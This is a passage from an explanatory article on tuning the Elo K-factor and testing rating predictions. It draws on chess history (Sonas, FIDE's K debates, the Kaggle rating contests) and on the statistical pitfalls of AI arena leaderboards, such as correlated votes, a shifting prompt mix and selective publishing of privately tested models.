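Suppose three models have ratings of 1200, 1100 and 1000. The top model's expected score against the bottom one is 0.76, but its actual average is 0.64, which gives a log loss of 0.689 for matches between these two. Halving every gap changes the ratings to 1150, 1100 and 1050 and keeps the models in the same order. The expected score falls to 0.64 and the loss to 0.653. This reduction of 0.036 is larger than the 0.020 difference in loss that rating noise alone should produce between K = 4 and K = 32 when the models' strengths are fixed.

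The gaps between the Ludo ratings were also too wide. Maitra and colleagues fitted a curve to the results, and its slope corresponded to a scale of about 500 in the Elo formula instead of 400, which is equivalent to shrinking every gap by a fifth. They had fixed the scale at 400, reasoning that it affects only the spread of the ratings, but that is true only if K changes in proportion.

For each K, the analyst should fit the prediction scale on the middle part of the matches and keep it fixed for the final part. Fitting the scale on the final part would tune it on the test data.

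### Why the best K looks better than it is

The measured loss for each K depends partly on luck because the test contains a limited number of matches. Choosing the K with the lowest loss therefore partly selects for good luck. If ten values of K were equally good and their luck independent, the one with the lowest loss would look about 1.5 standard errors better than it was. This advantage would disappear, on average, on new matches.

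*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) reanalysed large collections of tuning runs for machine-learning models. In about 10% of runs, the chosen setting did worse on new data than the default or the first setting tried. The loss was usually milder, and about 60% of runs showed none.

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the effect of tuning directly on the test data. They trained 36,000 models and, in each run, compared the setting that did best on the test set with the one that did best on separate validation data. Tuning on the test set can never lower the test score, and it raised scores significantly on every benchmark. But the average gain was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs in 20 of 24 combinations of model type and benchmark. The ranking of the model types barely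 changed when all of them were tuned the same way, though a comparison is unfair if only one side has been tuned on the test data.

The bias should be small when an analyst tunes only K on a large dataset, because neighbouring values of K make almost the same predictions and chance affects their scores in almost the same way. The risk of bias grows when the analyst also tunes starting ratings, experience thresholds and tie rules on a few thousand matches. *How I won the "Chess Ratings — Elo vs the Rest of the World" Competition* (Sismanis, 2010) reports that the entries that dominated the leaderboard in a public contest to improve on Elo for chess did very well on a small test set but failed to repeat this on the private held-out games.

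Stephenson's results also weakened on new data. Glicko improved on Elo with a constant K of 27 by 2.31% on matches from 2006 and by 1.11% on matches from 2007. Both systems had been tuned on the 2006 matches, so some of the fall may be ordinary variation between years, but the 2007 figure is the fairer estimate.

### Is the difference between two K values real?

Every match in the final part gives two losses, one for each K. The analyst subtracts one from the other, match by match, and averages the differences. If d is the average, s the standard deviation of the differences and n the number of matches, an approximate 95% interval is

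d ± 1.96 × s/√n

Comparing the losses match by match removes most of the luck in the results, because an upset raises the loss for both predictions. Suppose one K gives the favourite 0.60 in every match, the other gives 0.62, and the favourite really wins 60% of the time. The first K's true average loss is only 0.0008 lower. Over 10,000 matches, the interval for the paired difference is ±0.0008, just narrow enough to detect this advantage. Treating the two sets of losses as independent samples would widen the interval to ±0.006, and matching the paired precision would then take more than 50 times as many matches.

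The formula assumes that the differences are independent. In practice, a rating that is too high stays too high for many matches, so the true interval is usually wider. One solution is to group the differences by week, draw whole weeks at random with replacement, and recalculate the average a few thousand times. The middle 95% of those averages forms the interval. This method does not disturb the order of matches, because it resamples the losses from predictions already made. Thorrez gives no error bars, partly on the grounds that Elo depends on match order and so rules out resampling, but that objection applies only to resampling the matches before calculating the ratings. The interval does not account for luck in the earlier matches used to choose K.

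For accuracy, Tang, Zhang and colleagues used McNemar's test, which counts only the matches that one method predicted correctly and the other did not.

Arenas receive new votes every day, so analysts are tempted to recalculate the interval until it excludes zero. An ordinary 95% interval is too narrow for such repeated checks. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) gives intervals for the average difference between two forecasters that stay valid however often the analyst checks them and whenever the test stops. These intervals require no assumptions about how the outcomes arise, so they would also suit votes from a changing population of users.

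## What did chess learn from tuning K on future games?

The best-known attempt to choose K by prediction is *The Sonas Rating Formula* (2002), in which the statistician Jeff Sonas used a database of 266,000 games to recalculate strong chess players' ratings for 1994 to 2001 under many values of K. He then used the ratings to predict each month's games, and K = 24 gave the most accurate predictions. FIDE used K = 10 for players who had reached 2400, and even K = 40 predicted better than that. We would expect this from the drift formula, since 10 is proportionally further from 24 than 40 is.

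Sonas compared each player's total score for a month with the predicted total. In April 2000, for example, Bu Xiangzhi scored 12.5 points in 18 games. The Elo ratings predicted 10.25 points, an error of 2.25, while Sonas's proposed formula predicted 11.75, an error of 0.75. Errors in individual games can cancel out in a monthly total, so this is an easier test than checking the prediction for each game separately.

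### What the 60-month comparison measured

Sonas's formula had a smaller total error than FIDE's in all 60 months from January 1997 to December 2001. This result does not measure the effect of K, because the formula differed from FIDE's in three ways:

- K was 24 instead of 10.
- A straight line replaced Elo's curve for the expected score, and gave White a bonus worth about 35 points.
- Rapid games counted for 29% of a classical game and blitz games for 18%. FIDE's main list ignored both. Games at FIDE's newer, somewhat faster time limit counted for 83%.

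The straight line also changes the effect of K = 24. Between players with similar ratings, each extra rating point adds 0.116 percentage points to the expected score on Sonas's line and about 0.141 on Elo's original curve. Only the ratio of K to the rating scale matters, so K = 24 with the line behaves roughly like K = 20 with the curve. If Sonas used the line when he searched for the best K, his result supports a value of about 20 for FIDE's system.

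Sonas chose K, the line and the weights using games from the same years as the comparison. With so few settings and so many games, this probably made the formula look only slightly better than it was. A bigger problem, which took him years to recognise, was that the database consisted mainly of strong players.

### Did the top player change?

Sonas also compared monthly top-ten lists under different formulas, using Elo with K = 10, recalculated every month, as his baseline. On the list with K = 24, Anatoly Karpov's decline was much steeper, and Viswanathan Anand nearly caught Garry Kasparov in early 1998. Kasparov briefly fell from first to third on that list in late 2000, after he lost a match to Vladimir Kramnik and Anand won FIDE's championship. Sonas does not name the new leader, but it was presumably Kramnik or Anand, since Michael Adams was fourth.

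The K = 24 list seems to have used the straight line as well, so K was not the only change. But the line should have helped Kasparov. Sonas estimated that Elo's curve had lowered Kasparov's rating by about 15 points during 2000, and Kramnik's by only one or two, because Kasparov mostly faced weaker opponents. The larger K is therefore the more likely reason for Kasparov's fall. Adding rapid and blitz games barely changed the lists.

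A brief fall after two events could reflect a real change in a player's strength, or it could be too large an adjustment to a few results. Sonas's graphs of Viktor Korchnoi's career show how hard it is to tell. Between 1985 and 1992, Korchnoi's rating stayed almost entirely within a 50-point range at K = 10, but it ranged across about 100 points at K = 20 and nearly 200 at K = 32. Much of the movement at K = 32 could be chance, since the typical noise in a single rating at that K is about 53 points.

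### The 2009 dispute

In 2008 FIDE's General Assembly agreed to raise K to 20 for players who had reached 2400 and to 30 for those who had not, from July 2009. FIDE's leaders then wanted to delay the change and publish ratings under both rules for a year. In a letter reproduced in ChessBase's *FIDE* (2009), they supported a higher K but wrote that top players had prepared a protest. Under the new K, they wrote, "some players would be in and some would be out" of events in the world championship cycle, because ratings helped decide who qualified.

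The English grandmaster and mathematician John Nunn (2009), in *Nunn on the K-factor*, asked for proof that a larger K would make ratings more accurate. He argued that players' results vary randomly from one tournament to the next, so giving the latest tournament more weight could make predictions worse. He also feared that doubling K would help cheats, since a player who bought a game or invented a tournament would gain twice as many points.

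In *Rating debate*, Sonas (2009) replied that his 2002 article contained the proof, but he accepted that the test needed repeating on FIDE's official data because his own collection might not have covered new and lower-rated players properly. He also wanted to compare formulas published before the games were played, so that nobody could accuse him of fitting his formula to past results. He proposed to start both systems in 1999, let them diverge until 2002, and test them on the games played since his article. He expected his formula to win and promised to announce the outcome either way.

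In *Rating and K-factor* (2009), Nunn objected that FIDE was planning to change only K, while Sonas's evidence concerned a different system that used a straight line in place of Elo's curve. This is a sound objection to the 60-month result. It is weaker against the separate search over K values, although the straight line may have affected that search too.

Nunn also showed that the effect of K depends on how often the ratings are updated. He recalculated the 2008 rating of Farid Abbasov, an improving player who played 80 games that year. These are the ratings Abbasov would have had on 1 January 2009:

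| Rating lists | K = 10 | K = 20 | K = 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 2576 | 2646 | 2701 |
| Every three months | 2557 | 2581 | 2585 |
| Every month | 2554 | 2572 | 2577 |

An annual list scores every game against the player's rating from the previous January, so Abbasov keeps gaining points as if he had not yet improved. Judging by the figures, he started near 2506 and performed at roughly 2570, so the annual list at K = 28 would have overshot his performance by about 130 points. The same can happen on any leaderboard that processes a large batch of matches before updating its predictions.

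### Current form and lasting strength

Hans Arild Runde, who edited a live chess ratings site, argued in his contribution to *Rating debate* that a larger K may predict a player's next event better because it follows current form, but that this would not make it a better measure of lasting strength. His example was Vassily Ivanchuk, whose results varied so much that a fast-moving rating would probably predict them better without describing his ability better.

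Suppose a player's lasting strength is 2700, but the player performs at 2750 for 20 games. If the rating starts at 2700 and the opponents are evenly matched, it reaches about 2725 at K = 24 and 2712 at K = 10. If the good form continues into the next month, the K = 24 rating is closer to the player's level that month. If the player instead stops playing for a year and returns without the good form, the K = 10 rating is closer. The better value of K therefore depends on how far ahead the ratings are used to predict.

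The grandmaster Dmitriy Jakovenko described K as a belief about how much the last 20 games should count compared with all earlier games. When the players are closely matched, those 20 games supply about a quarter of the rating at K = 10 and half at K = 24.

The drift formula gives some support to Runde's explanation. K = 24 would be ideal if a player's strength moved randomly by about 12 points per game, or typically 120 points over 100 games. That is a lot for an established grandmaster's lasting strength to change, but it is more plausible if temporary form is included. But form is probably not the whole explanation, because Stephenson predicted a whole year of games at a time and still arrived at a constant K of 27. A single K for everyone also has to suit young players who are improving quickly, which raises the best value.

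### FIDE's own data gave a different answer

By June 2009 Sonas had FIDE's complete results for 1999 to 2009 and had changed his mind. In *Ratings Summit in Athens* (2009), he wrote that doubling K "could quite likely be a very poor move". He trusted the new analysis more because it covered every player and followed nearly all of FIDE's rules. The 2002 analysis had used a smaller, unofficial set of games and had no method for adding new players. It had also looked for a single K, while FIDE already used 25 for newcomers, 15 for most players and 10 for those who had reached 2400. Sonas gave no error figures for the reversal, so we don't know how large it was.

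FIDE's deputy president, Georgios Makropoulos, raised another difficulty at the Athens meeting. Improving players score more than their ratings predict, and he thought part of this gap should count as improvement rather than rating error. This is a fair explanation of the gap, but if a rating is supposed to describe a player's strength today, being out of date is still an error.

The meeting recommended sending the increase back to FIDE's Qualification Commission, and the Presidential Board agreed, according to FIDE's *K Factor Meeting in Athens* (2009). In October the commission put off its proposal until the 2010 congress.

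Sonas ran a more detailed test in 2013, using a program he built to recalculate all ratings since 2008 under alternative rules. FIDE's *Summary Report of QC Council Meeting* (2013) gives the results for each group of players. Raising K from 10 would have made the top ratings less accurate. Raising the other two K values, then 15 and 30, to 20 and 40 would have improved accuracy across the whole pool. Letting young players keep the highest K even after 100 games also helped.

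The commission therefore recommended K values of 20 and 40 and left the value for top players at 10, and FIDE still uses all three. Slightly smaller increases, to 18 and 36, had given slightly better predictions, but the commission preferred round numbers so that players could calculate rating changes by hand. The test on FIDE's data is evidence against K = 24 for players who have reached 2400, the group for which Sonas had most wanted a change.

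### Two public contests

In 2010 Sonas organised a contest on Kaggle, a site for prediction competitions, to find a rating method that predicted results better than Elo. Entrants received 65,053 games among 8,631 top players. They then had to predict 7,809 later games, according to KDnuggets' *New competition* (2010). The score was the typical error in predicting a player's total points for a month, so lower was better.

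Sonas entered Elo as a benchmark. The Week in Chess' *Elo vs The Rest of the World (Rating System Competition)* reported that Elo led for a few hours and was 14th of 80 entries after a week. Databuff's (2010) *Elo Chess Rating System Topped By Proposed Replacements* reported that the best entries had outperformed it by more than 8% at the halfway point. Yannis Sismanis won with a score of 0.69477, and the tenth-placed entry scored 0.70018, less than 1% worse.

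Colin (2010), who finished tenth in the *Kaggle Chess Ratings Competition*, tuned his method on games chosen at random from the whole period. He later acknowledged that other entrants got better results by tuning on the most recent games. Training on only the latest half of the data also improved his predictions. The public leaderboard was noisy because it used only a fifth of the test games. Colin had slipped to about 23rd on it, but rose to tenth when the organisers scored the rest.

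The second contest, in 2011, was larger. *The Deloitte/FIDE Chess Rating Challenge* (Sonas, 2011) describes a training set of about two million games among 54,000 players from 1999 to 2009. Contestants had to predict the results of about 88,000 pairings from early 2010, and the organisers scored each game separately by log loss. Tim Salimans came first among 189 teams, and Elo came 80th.

Some entrants found that the pairings in the list of games to predict gave clues about the results. Many chess tournaments use the Swiss system, which pairs players who have the same score so far, so a player listed against unusually strong opponents had probably been winning. Sonas found that the leading methods were still the best without these clues, and he closed the loophole for a follow-up test on 112,837 games from April to June 2010.

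In the follow-up, Elo's average error was 0.257, while an average of the two best teams' predictions had an error of 0.248. The contest used base-10 logarithms, so these are log losses of 0.592 and 0.571 on the usual natural-log scale. The difference of 0.021 is about as large as the extra loss expected from rating noise when K is 32 instead of 4.

Neither contest isolated the effect of K, because the winning methods changed several parts of the system together. But tuning Elo's settings does not seem to have been enough to compete. ChessBase's *The Deloitte/FIDE Chess Rating Challenge* reported that after one week of the second contest, the leading team was already 9% more accurate than the best version of Elo that Sonas could produce. The second-place entrant, known as Sami, estimated the difference between players separately for each pair. He gave the example of Alexei Shirov, who to his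 knowledge had never beaten Kasparov despite having a similar rating. Estimating each pair separately can improve predictions, but it does not produce a single ranking.

The better predictors also rated some players differently from Elo. Three of the leading systems ranked Alexander Grischuk eighth or ninth in the world, while Elo ranked him twelfth, and they rated Boris Gelfand lower than Elo did. Grischuk reached the final of the 2011 Candidates matches, where he lost to Gelfand. Elo would have given odds of 28 to 1 against Gelfand winning the event, and the three systems would have averaged 35 to 1. One short event is far too little evidence to show whether Elo or the other systems rated the two players more accurately.

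### What Elo++ added

Sismanis called his winning system from 2010 Elo++. It keeps one rating per player and a logistic curve, with a bonus for White worth about 35 Elo points, but it fits all the games together. Sismanis chose the ratings that made this total as small as possible:

Σ w(S − E)² + λ Σ(r − a)²

The first sum measures the prediction errors across games. Each game has a weight w that depends on when it was played. A game from the latest month counts fully, and one from halfway through the period counts about a quarter as much. The second sum runs over players and penalises the distance between each player's rating r and a, the average rating of the player's opponents, with recent opponents counting more. The constant λ sets the strength of this penalty.

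The main addition in Elo++ was a penalty that pulls a player's rating towards the ratings of their opponents. Strong players mostly enter tournaments with other strong players, so opponents' ratings help to estimate a player's strength when there are few results. If a newcomer wins all three games against opponents rated around 2200, a fit without the penalty could push the newcomer's rating up without limit. Elo++ keeps it nearer to 2200 until more results arrive. The penalty would work poorly in an arena that pairs models at random, because a model's opponents would then be little guide to its strength.

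Elo++ has separate settings for reducing the weight of old results and for limiting how far a newcomer's rating can jump, whereas K controls both in sequential Elo. Sismanis fixed the time weights after experimenting and used cross-validation to choose only λ and the bonus for White. He submitted the winning entry within the first four weeks. He then moved to more complicated models because results on the public leaderboard didn't match his own tests, and later regretted the switch.

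Elo++ also ranked Anand second, with 2802 points, although he was first on the official Elo list with 2801. Sismanis warned against reading much into this comparison because the official ratings were probably based on more games and players than the contest data included.

### Why FIDE moved the ratings closer together

Sonas (2011), in *The Elo rating system*, analysed 1.54 million games from FIDE's records and found that the results followed a logistic curve rather than the straight line in his 2002 formula. The straight line reappeared when he kept only games between players rated at least 2200. His 2002 database had contained mostly strong players, so the line had come from the choice of data. He had repeated the mistake by restricting the 2010 contest to top players, and he included the whole pool in 2011.

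The new analysis also showed that favourites scored less than Elo predicted, as if every rating gap were a fifth too wide. The problem was worse by 2024. *Compression and Calculation Improvements* (Sonas, 2024) reported that players with a 200-point advantage had scored 68% over the previous five years, while FIDE's table predicted 76%. Among players rated between 1000 and 2000, the real differences in strength were only about 60% of the differences in rating.

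Sonas mainly blamed the formula for first ratings. Many new players, often young, received ratings that were too low and then took points from established opponents. Those opponents became underrated and took points from others, which stretched the ratings downwards. Until about 2014, newcomers rated too high had roughly balanced those rated too low, but first ratings that were too low had since become much more common.

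His remedy was a single adjustment for everyone rated below 2000:

new rating = old rating + 0.4 × (2000 − old rating)

The adjustment would move players rated 1500 and 1600 to 1700 and 1760. The stronger player's expected score against the weaker one would fall from 0.64 to 0.59, but their order would stay the same. FIDE applied the adjustment on 1 March 2024, and *FIDE adds rating points to more than 300 000 players* put the number of players affected at about 350,000.

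FIDE's *New rating regulations come into force* (2024) lists other changes that took effect on the same day. The minimum rating rose from 1000 to 1400. When calculating a player's first rating, FIDE now adds two imaginary draws against opponents rated 1800, which pulls extreme results towards the middle, much as the penalty in Elo++ does. FIDE's 400-point rule treats any larger rating gap as 400 points, which caps the favourite's expected score at 92%. Since 2022 a player had been able to benefit from the cap only once per event, and FIDE removed that limit.

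Sonas tested the plan by recalculating ratings as if FIDE had made the changes in January 2022, using the games played since. The full adjustment removed about two-thirds of the favourites' shortfall, and an adjustment half as large removed about a third. He had used simulations on past games to design the changes, so results from after March 2024 would be a stricter test.

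## Are arena votes independent matches between models of stable skill?

As LMSYS argued when it gave up sequential Elo, an AI model with fixed weights does not improve or decline the way a chess player does. If nothing else changed, ratings would have no drift to track, and the best choice would be to fit all the votes at once or use a K-factor that shrinks towards zero.

A model's rating can drift even when its weights stay the same. Its provider may run it differently, voters may ask different questions or judge answers more strictly, and new opponents may join the arena. Votes from the same person or on the same prompt can also be correlated, which makes a test on held-out matches look more precise than it is.

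### What can change behind a model's name?

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) checked which of the 129 models in Arena's public vote log for May 2023 to August 2024 had fixed versions. Thirty-three were dated snapshots that companies publish as unchanging, and 73 had published weights. The other 23 names could refer to a changing model, and included consumer products, models that search the web, and undated names such as gemini-pro. About 30% of the votes involved at least one of these 23 names.

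Even a fixed version can behave differently if the company changes its hidden instructions or the limit on answer length. Chen and colleagues looked for such changes by examining the length of each model's answers. The main snapshots showed only small trends, but just eight models passed a strict stability test.

In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), researchers asked chatbots to score the same items repeatedly over several weeks. Between the first day and the twenty-fifth, the scores for presidential actions typically drifted by only another 0.06 to 0.14 points, but Mistral's drift reached 1.0 because of a change of system.

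A model's rating also depends on which opponents it faces. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) found that votes between closely related models are more one-sided than their ratings imply. Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decisive votes against Llama 3 8B, a lead of 105 Elo points, but their results against common opponents implied 60.3%, a lead of 73. If the platform paired the two models more often, their ratings would move apart even if neither model changed.

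In sequential Elo, newcomers also shift the whole scale, because a strong newcomer that starts at 1000 takes points from the models already there. If it is really 245 points better than the average of 50 existing models, each of them loses about 5 points by the time the ratings settle. This doesn't affect their order while they all stay active, but a retired model keeps its old, higher rating.

### Stricter voters and different prompts

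Arena voters can reject both answers as bad. Chen and colleagues studied 1.26 million votes on pairs of fixed models and found that, for the same pair, the share of these rejections rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share averaged 17.1% over the whole period. Controlling for language, task and difficulty barely changed the estimated rise. The rise was just as clear when the researchers compared voters' later votes with their own earlier ones, so new voters were not the only cause. People probably expected more as better models appeared, although closer reading could also explain the data.

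Choices between the two answers were steadier. When voters picked a winner, they chose the stronger model about two-thirds of the time, and this share showed no trend over seven months of 2024 (the 95% interval for the total change was −1.9 to +1.9 points). In 2023, it had fallen as far as 9.4 points below its May level, when votes were few and covered a small set of early models. This share also pools all pairs of models, so a rise for one pair can hide a fall for another.

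Stricter voters can still affect the ratings if a leaderboard counts "both are bad" as a tie. Suppose the stronger of two models wins two-thirds of the decisive votes. If 70% of all votes are decisive, its average score is 0.617, which corresponds to a lead of 83 points. If only 56% are decisive, a fall roughly as large as Chen and colleagues estimated for 2024, its score drops to 0.593 and its lead to 66 points. The lead shrinks even though neither model has changed and the stronger one still wins two-thirds of the decisive votes. But a popular model receives thousands of votes in seven months, so the change per vote is tiny, and the best K for tracking it would be well below 1.

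The prompts changed faster. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Russian prompts grew from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. Chinese prompts made up 5–7% in 2023 and 16.4% in March 2024, when the platform introduced a Chinese leaderboard. By January 2025 their share had fallen back to 6.2%.

The mix of tasks is also unusual. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 30% of the prompts in a 2025 Arena release concerned programming and software development. More than 1,000 prompts were just a greeting, such as "hi there". Voters picked a winner in 79% of these matches, although the two answers often hardly differed.

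### Would a tuned K follow the models or the audience?

Suppose model A has an expected score of 0.65 against model B on Chinese prompts and 0.49 on all others. When 6% of the prompts are Chinese, the two models are level overall. At the March 2024 share of 16.4%, A leads by 11 points, which is more than Gemini 4 Carbon's lead in November 2026. By January 2025 the lead has disappeared. Neither model changes during this time, and B remains slightly better for users who write in English.

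When the voting audience changes, a K large enough to keep up with the change predicts the next match better, because the next voter comes from the same audience as the last few. A larger K lowers log loss in the same way whether a model has improved or the audience has changed. An analyst who finds that K = 16 predicts better than K = 4 therefore can't conclude that the models' abilities are changing.

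One check is to tune K only on matches between models whose weights don't change, leaving out the early matches in which ratings are still settling. If a large K still predicts best, something other than changes in the weights must be moving the ratings. Repeating the test within a single language or task would show whether the mix of prompts is the cause.

Fixed models can also help remove a shift that affects all models. Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly change in "both are bad" votes from pairs that did not include a given model, then subtracted it from that model's results. For 18 frequently judged models, this reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. The method would not correct the shift in the Chinese example, which helps one model at the expense of the other.

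### How much is one more vote worth?

The usual error bars treat every vote as a separate piece of evidence. Ten votes from one person contain less information than ten votes from ten people, because the person's tastes affect all of them. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of votes per person and ρ is the correlation between two votes from the same person. If each person casts ten votes and the correlation is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45. The variance of an average is then 1.45 times as large as for independent votes and the standard error is 20% larger, so ten thousand votes give the same precision as about 6,900 independent ones.

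A correlation of 0.05 is only an example, but it would not require extreme disagreement. For two evenly matched models, it means people's individual chances of choosing A vary around 50% with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points.

Arena's votes are spread very unevenly among people. In the data from Chen and colleagues, the most active 1% of voter identifiers cast 22% of the votes on fixed pairs. The average identifier cast about three votes, but the average vote came from an identifier with at least 14. The formula should use the second average as m when people vote different numbers of times. At ρ = 0.05, this gives a design effect of at least 1.65, compared with 1.1 for m = 3. That figure applies to an average over all votes. The effect on the gap between two particular models should be smaller, since one person's votes cover many different pairs.

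Votes cast at about the same time can also be correlated. When Chen and colleagues allowed for correlation only within each pair of models, the standard error of the monthly rise in "both are bad" votes was 0.07 points. When they also allowed for events that affected a whole week, it rose to 0.18, which implies six or seven times the variance. A voter's previous match seems to have little effect, since people were no harsher after seeing a strong model than after seeing a weak one.

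Bakshi and colleagues found that results across model pairs in the 2024 log varied 1.71 times as much as they would if votes were independent and the Bradley–Terry odds were correct. In a smaller 2025 release the factor was 1.13. Wrong odds produce more excess variation when each pair has more votes. The 2024 data had about five times as many votes per pair, and its excess above 1 was also about five times as large (0.71 compared with 0.13), so the lower factor in 2025 does not show that votes had become more independent.

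### Repeated prompts, coordinated votes and chosen pairings

Repeated prompts create the same problem as repeated voters. Jung and colleagues found 205 near-identical versions of a question about the number of r's in "strawberry". If votes on that question had a correlation of 0.05, the 205 votes would carry about as much information as 18 independent votes. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single-turn conversations that Arena had sent to their company's models between November 2024 and April 2025. Removing duplicates and near-duplicates shrank the data by 20% on average.

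*Certified Corruption Budgets* (2026) reports that Arena's official analysis of the 2024 log reduces the weight of this repetition by keeping only a sample of the votes on the most repeated 0.1% of prompts. This lowers the total from 1.80 million votes to 1.67 million.

Coordinated voting is a more extreme form of dependence. If a group agrees to support one model, its votes reflect a single decision, however many people or accounts take part. A random split would use some of those votes to fit the ratings and others to test them, so ratings distorted by the group would seem to predict well. *Certified Corruption Budgets* calculates how many forged votes a ranking claim can withstand. The number was as high as about 2,000 for well-separated models, but the closest pairs had no guaranteed protection.

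Pairings are not random either. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) describes Arena's published method, which favours the pairs expected to most reduce uncertainty in the scores. The exact rule behind the 2024 log is not public. Choosing opponents from past results doesn't in itself bias a Bradley–Terry fit, as long as the platform picks the pair before the user votes and the Bradley–Terry model is correct. But if the platform mainly shows close matches, the average log loss used to test K mainly reflects those matches, and a K that predicts them well may do worse on a random pair. Weighting each match by the inverse of its pair's frequency would reduce this problem but would add noise from rare pairs.

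### Splits by voter, prompt and date

A random split overstates certainty in two ways. The same people and prompts appear in both the training and test sets, so the test partly measures how well the ratings fit tastes already reflected in the training votes. The ordinary interval is also calculated as if the test votes were independent. In the earlier example of two K values whose losses differed by 0.0008, 10,000 independent matches gave an interval of ±0.0008. With a design effect of 1.45, the interval widens to about ±0.0010, which is too wide to detect the difference.

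To split by voter, the analyst randomly assigns each person, with all of their votes, to the training group or the test group. Sequential Elo still processes all matches in chronological order, but only training votes update the ratings. The analyst uses the test votes to score the predictions. The result shows how well the ratings predict the votes of people who had no part in setting them.

A split by prompt keeps all copies and close paraphrases of a prompt in one group and tests whether the ratings carry over to new questions. A split by date tests whether they carry over to later votes, but it doesn't remove repeated prompts. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January.

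An analyst can combine these splits. Reserving 20% of voters and the last 20% of votes leaves only about 4% of the votes for a test on new voters in the later period. That is still about 72,000 of the 1.8 million votes in the 2024 log. For the error bars, the analyst can draw whole voters with replacement, as with whole weeks in the earlier method.

The public datasets allow different splits:

- The 2024 log has the date, language and task tags of each vote, plus a scrambled voter identifier. The identifier comes from the network address, so an office may look like one voter and a traveller like several. There is no prompt text, so a full split by prompt is impossible.
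- The 140k release has 135,634 votes from April to July 2025, with prompts, both answers, dates, languages and task tags. It does not identify voters.
- The 100k release has 106,134 votes with answers from June to August 2024. It overlaps the end of the 2024 log, so matching the two might allow all three splits for those months.

The HUMAINE dataset, released with *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), allows comparisons between kinds of voters. It includes the age, ethnicity and political affiliation of participants recruited in the United States and Britain. Participants could take part more than once, so analyzing this dataset also requires a method that allows for repeated votes.

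### "The Leaderboard Illusion" and the platform's reply

Some of the unevenness in the data comes from the platform's own policies. Singh and colleagues, several of whom worked at the AI company Cohere, studied 243 models and about two million Arena matches. They mainly objected that companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best. Between January and March 2025 they identified 27 private models from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google.

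The highest of several scores is partly luck, as is the best of several K values. If 27 versions were equally good, the highest score would be about two standard errors too high on average. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

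LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the identical copies had overlapping error ranges. That is true, and a gap of 17 points is unsurprising when each score has a margin of about 20. But it doesn't answer the objection, because a company free to choose between the two scores would still publish the higher one, 1069.

The two sides also disagreed about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues simulated it, and their paper gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena objected that the result depended on how much variation between versions the researchers had assumed. Its own estimate was 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. That is plausible for luck alone, because if each version had 3,000 near-even votes, the best of 50 equally good versions should score 12 to 14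 points too high. Arena's estimate leaves out the gain from finding a version that is actually better, which Arena regards as a benefit of testing.

Arena also argued that the bias fades as new votes arrive. If a model's developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, Arena planned to mark the model's score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes. In a batch fit that keeps the test votes, an 11-point bias from 3,000 votes would fall to 6.6 points after 2,000 new ones, still close to Carbon's 7-point lead. Sequential Elo with K = 4 would lose almost all of the bias over the same 2,000 matches, but the typical noise in each rating would be about 19 points.

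Singh and colleagues saw no private models from academic laboratories and concluded that only some developers knew they could test models privately. Arena replied that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit models, subject to capacity. It had helped Cohere test nine models before release in early 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI.

Sampling was uneven as well. On the busiest days, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of matches, while the highest rate for the smaller company Reka was 3.3%. Arena said it shows the best models more often to improve users' experience. Uneven sampling affects any attempt to tune K. If one model has ten times as many matches as another, errors in its rating are corrected in a tenth of the time, and it counts ten times as much in the average log loss. The chosen K would therefore mainly suit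 the models that the platform shows most.

The dispute about open models was partly over definitions. Arena rejected a figure of 8.8% for open models' share of the data and gave 40.9%. Singh and colleagues published estimates of 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for models with only their weights available. These add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

Singh and colleagues also found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in matches, although the platform's code listed only 47 as retired. They simulated the effect of retiring a model, using four models and a mix of prompts that shifted from one task to another. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% on the second. Retiring D halfway through changed the Bradley–Terry ranking of the remaining models because D's record covered mainly the first task. The differences between tasks were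 extreme, so the simulation shows that retirement can reorder a leaderboard, but not how often it does. Arena promised to mark retired models clearly.

### When voters disagree about which model is better

A single rating per model also assumes that people broadly agree. Haghtalab and colleagues give an example with six models, a to f. In one population, 60% of people rank them from a to f and 40% rank them in reverse. In another, people hold ten different rankings, but the votes between each pair of models split in the same proportions as in the first population. A Bradley–Terry fit puts a first and f last in both cases.

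The top three models include everyone's favourite in the second population, but in the first they are the three that 40% of people like least. A test on randomly chosen held-out votes couldn't distinguish the populations, because any set of ratings would have the same log loss on both. Votes linked by person would reveal the difference, because everyone in the first population follows one of two opposite orders, so two votes by one person on the same pair always agree and ρ is 1.

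Real disagreements are milder. HUMAINE asked 23,404 people to compare 28 models in conversations of at least three turns. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over, while Gemini 2.5 Pro led in the older groups in both the US and the UK. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, because many mid-ranked models were too close to separate. But HUMAINE balanced its sample sizes, so chance is unlikely to explain why age mattered more than politics or ethnicity.

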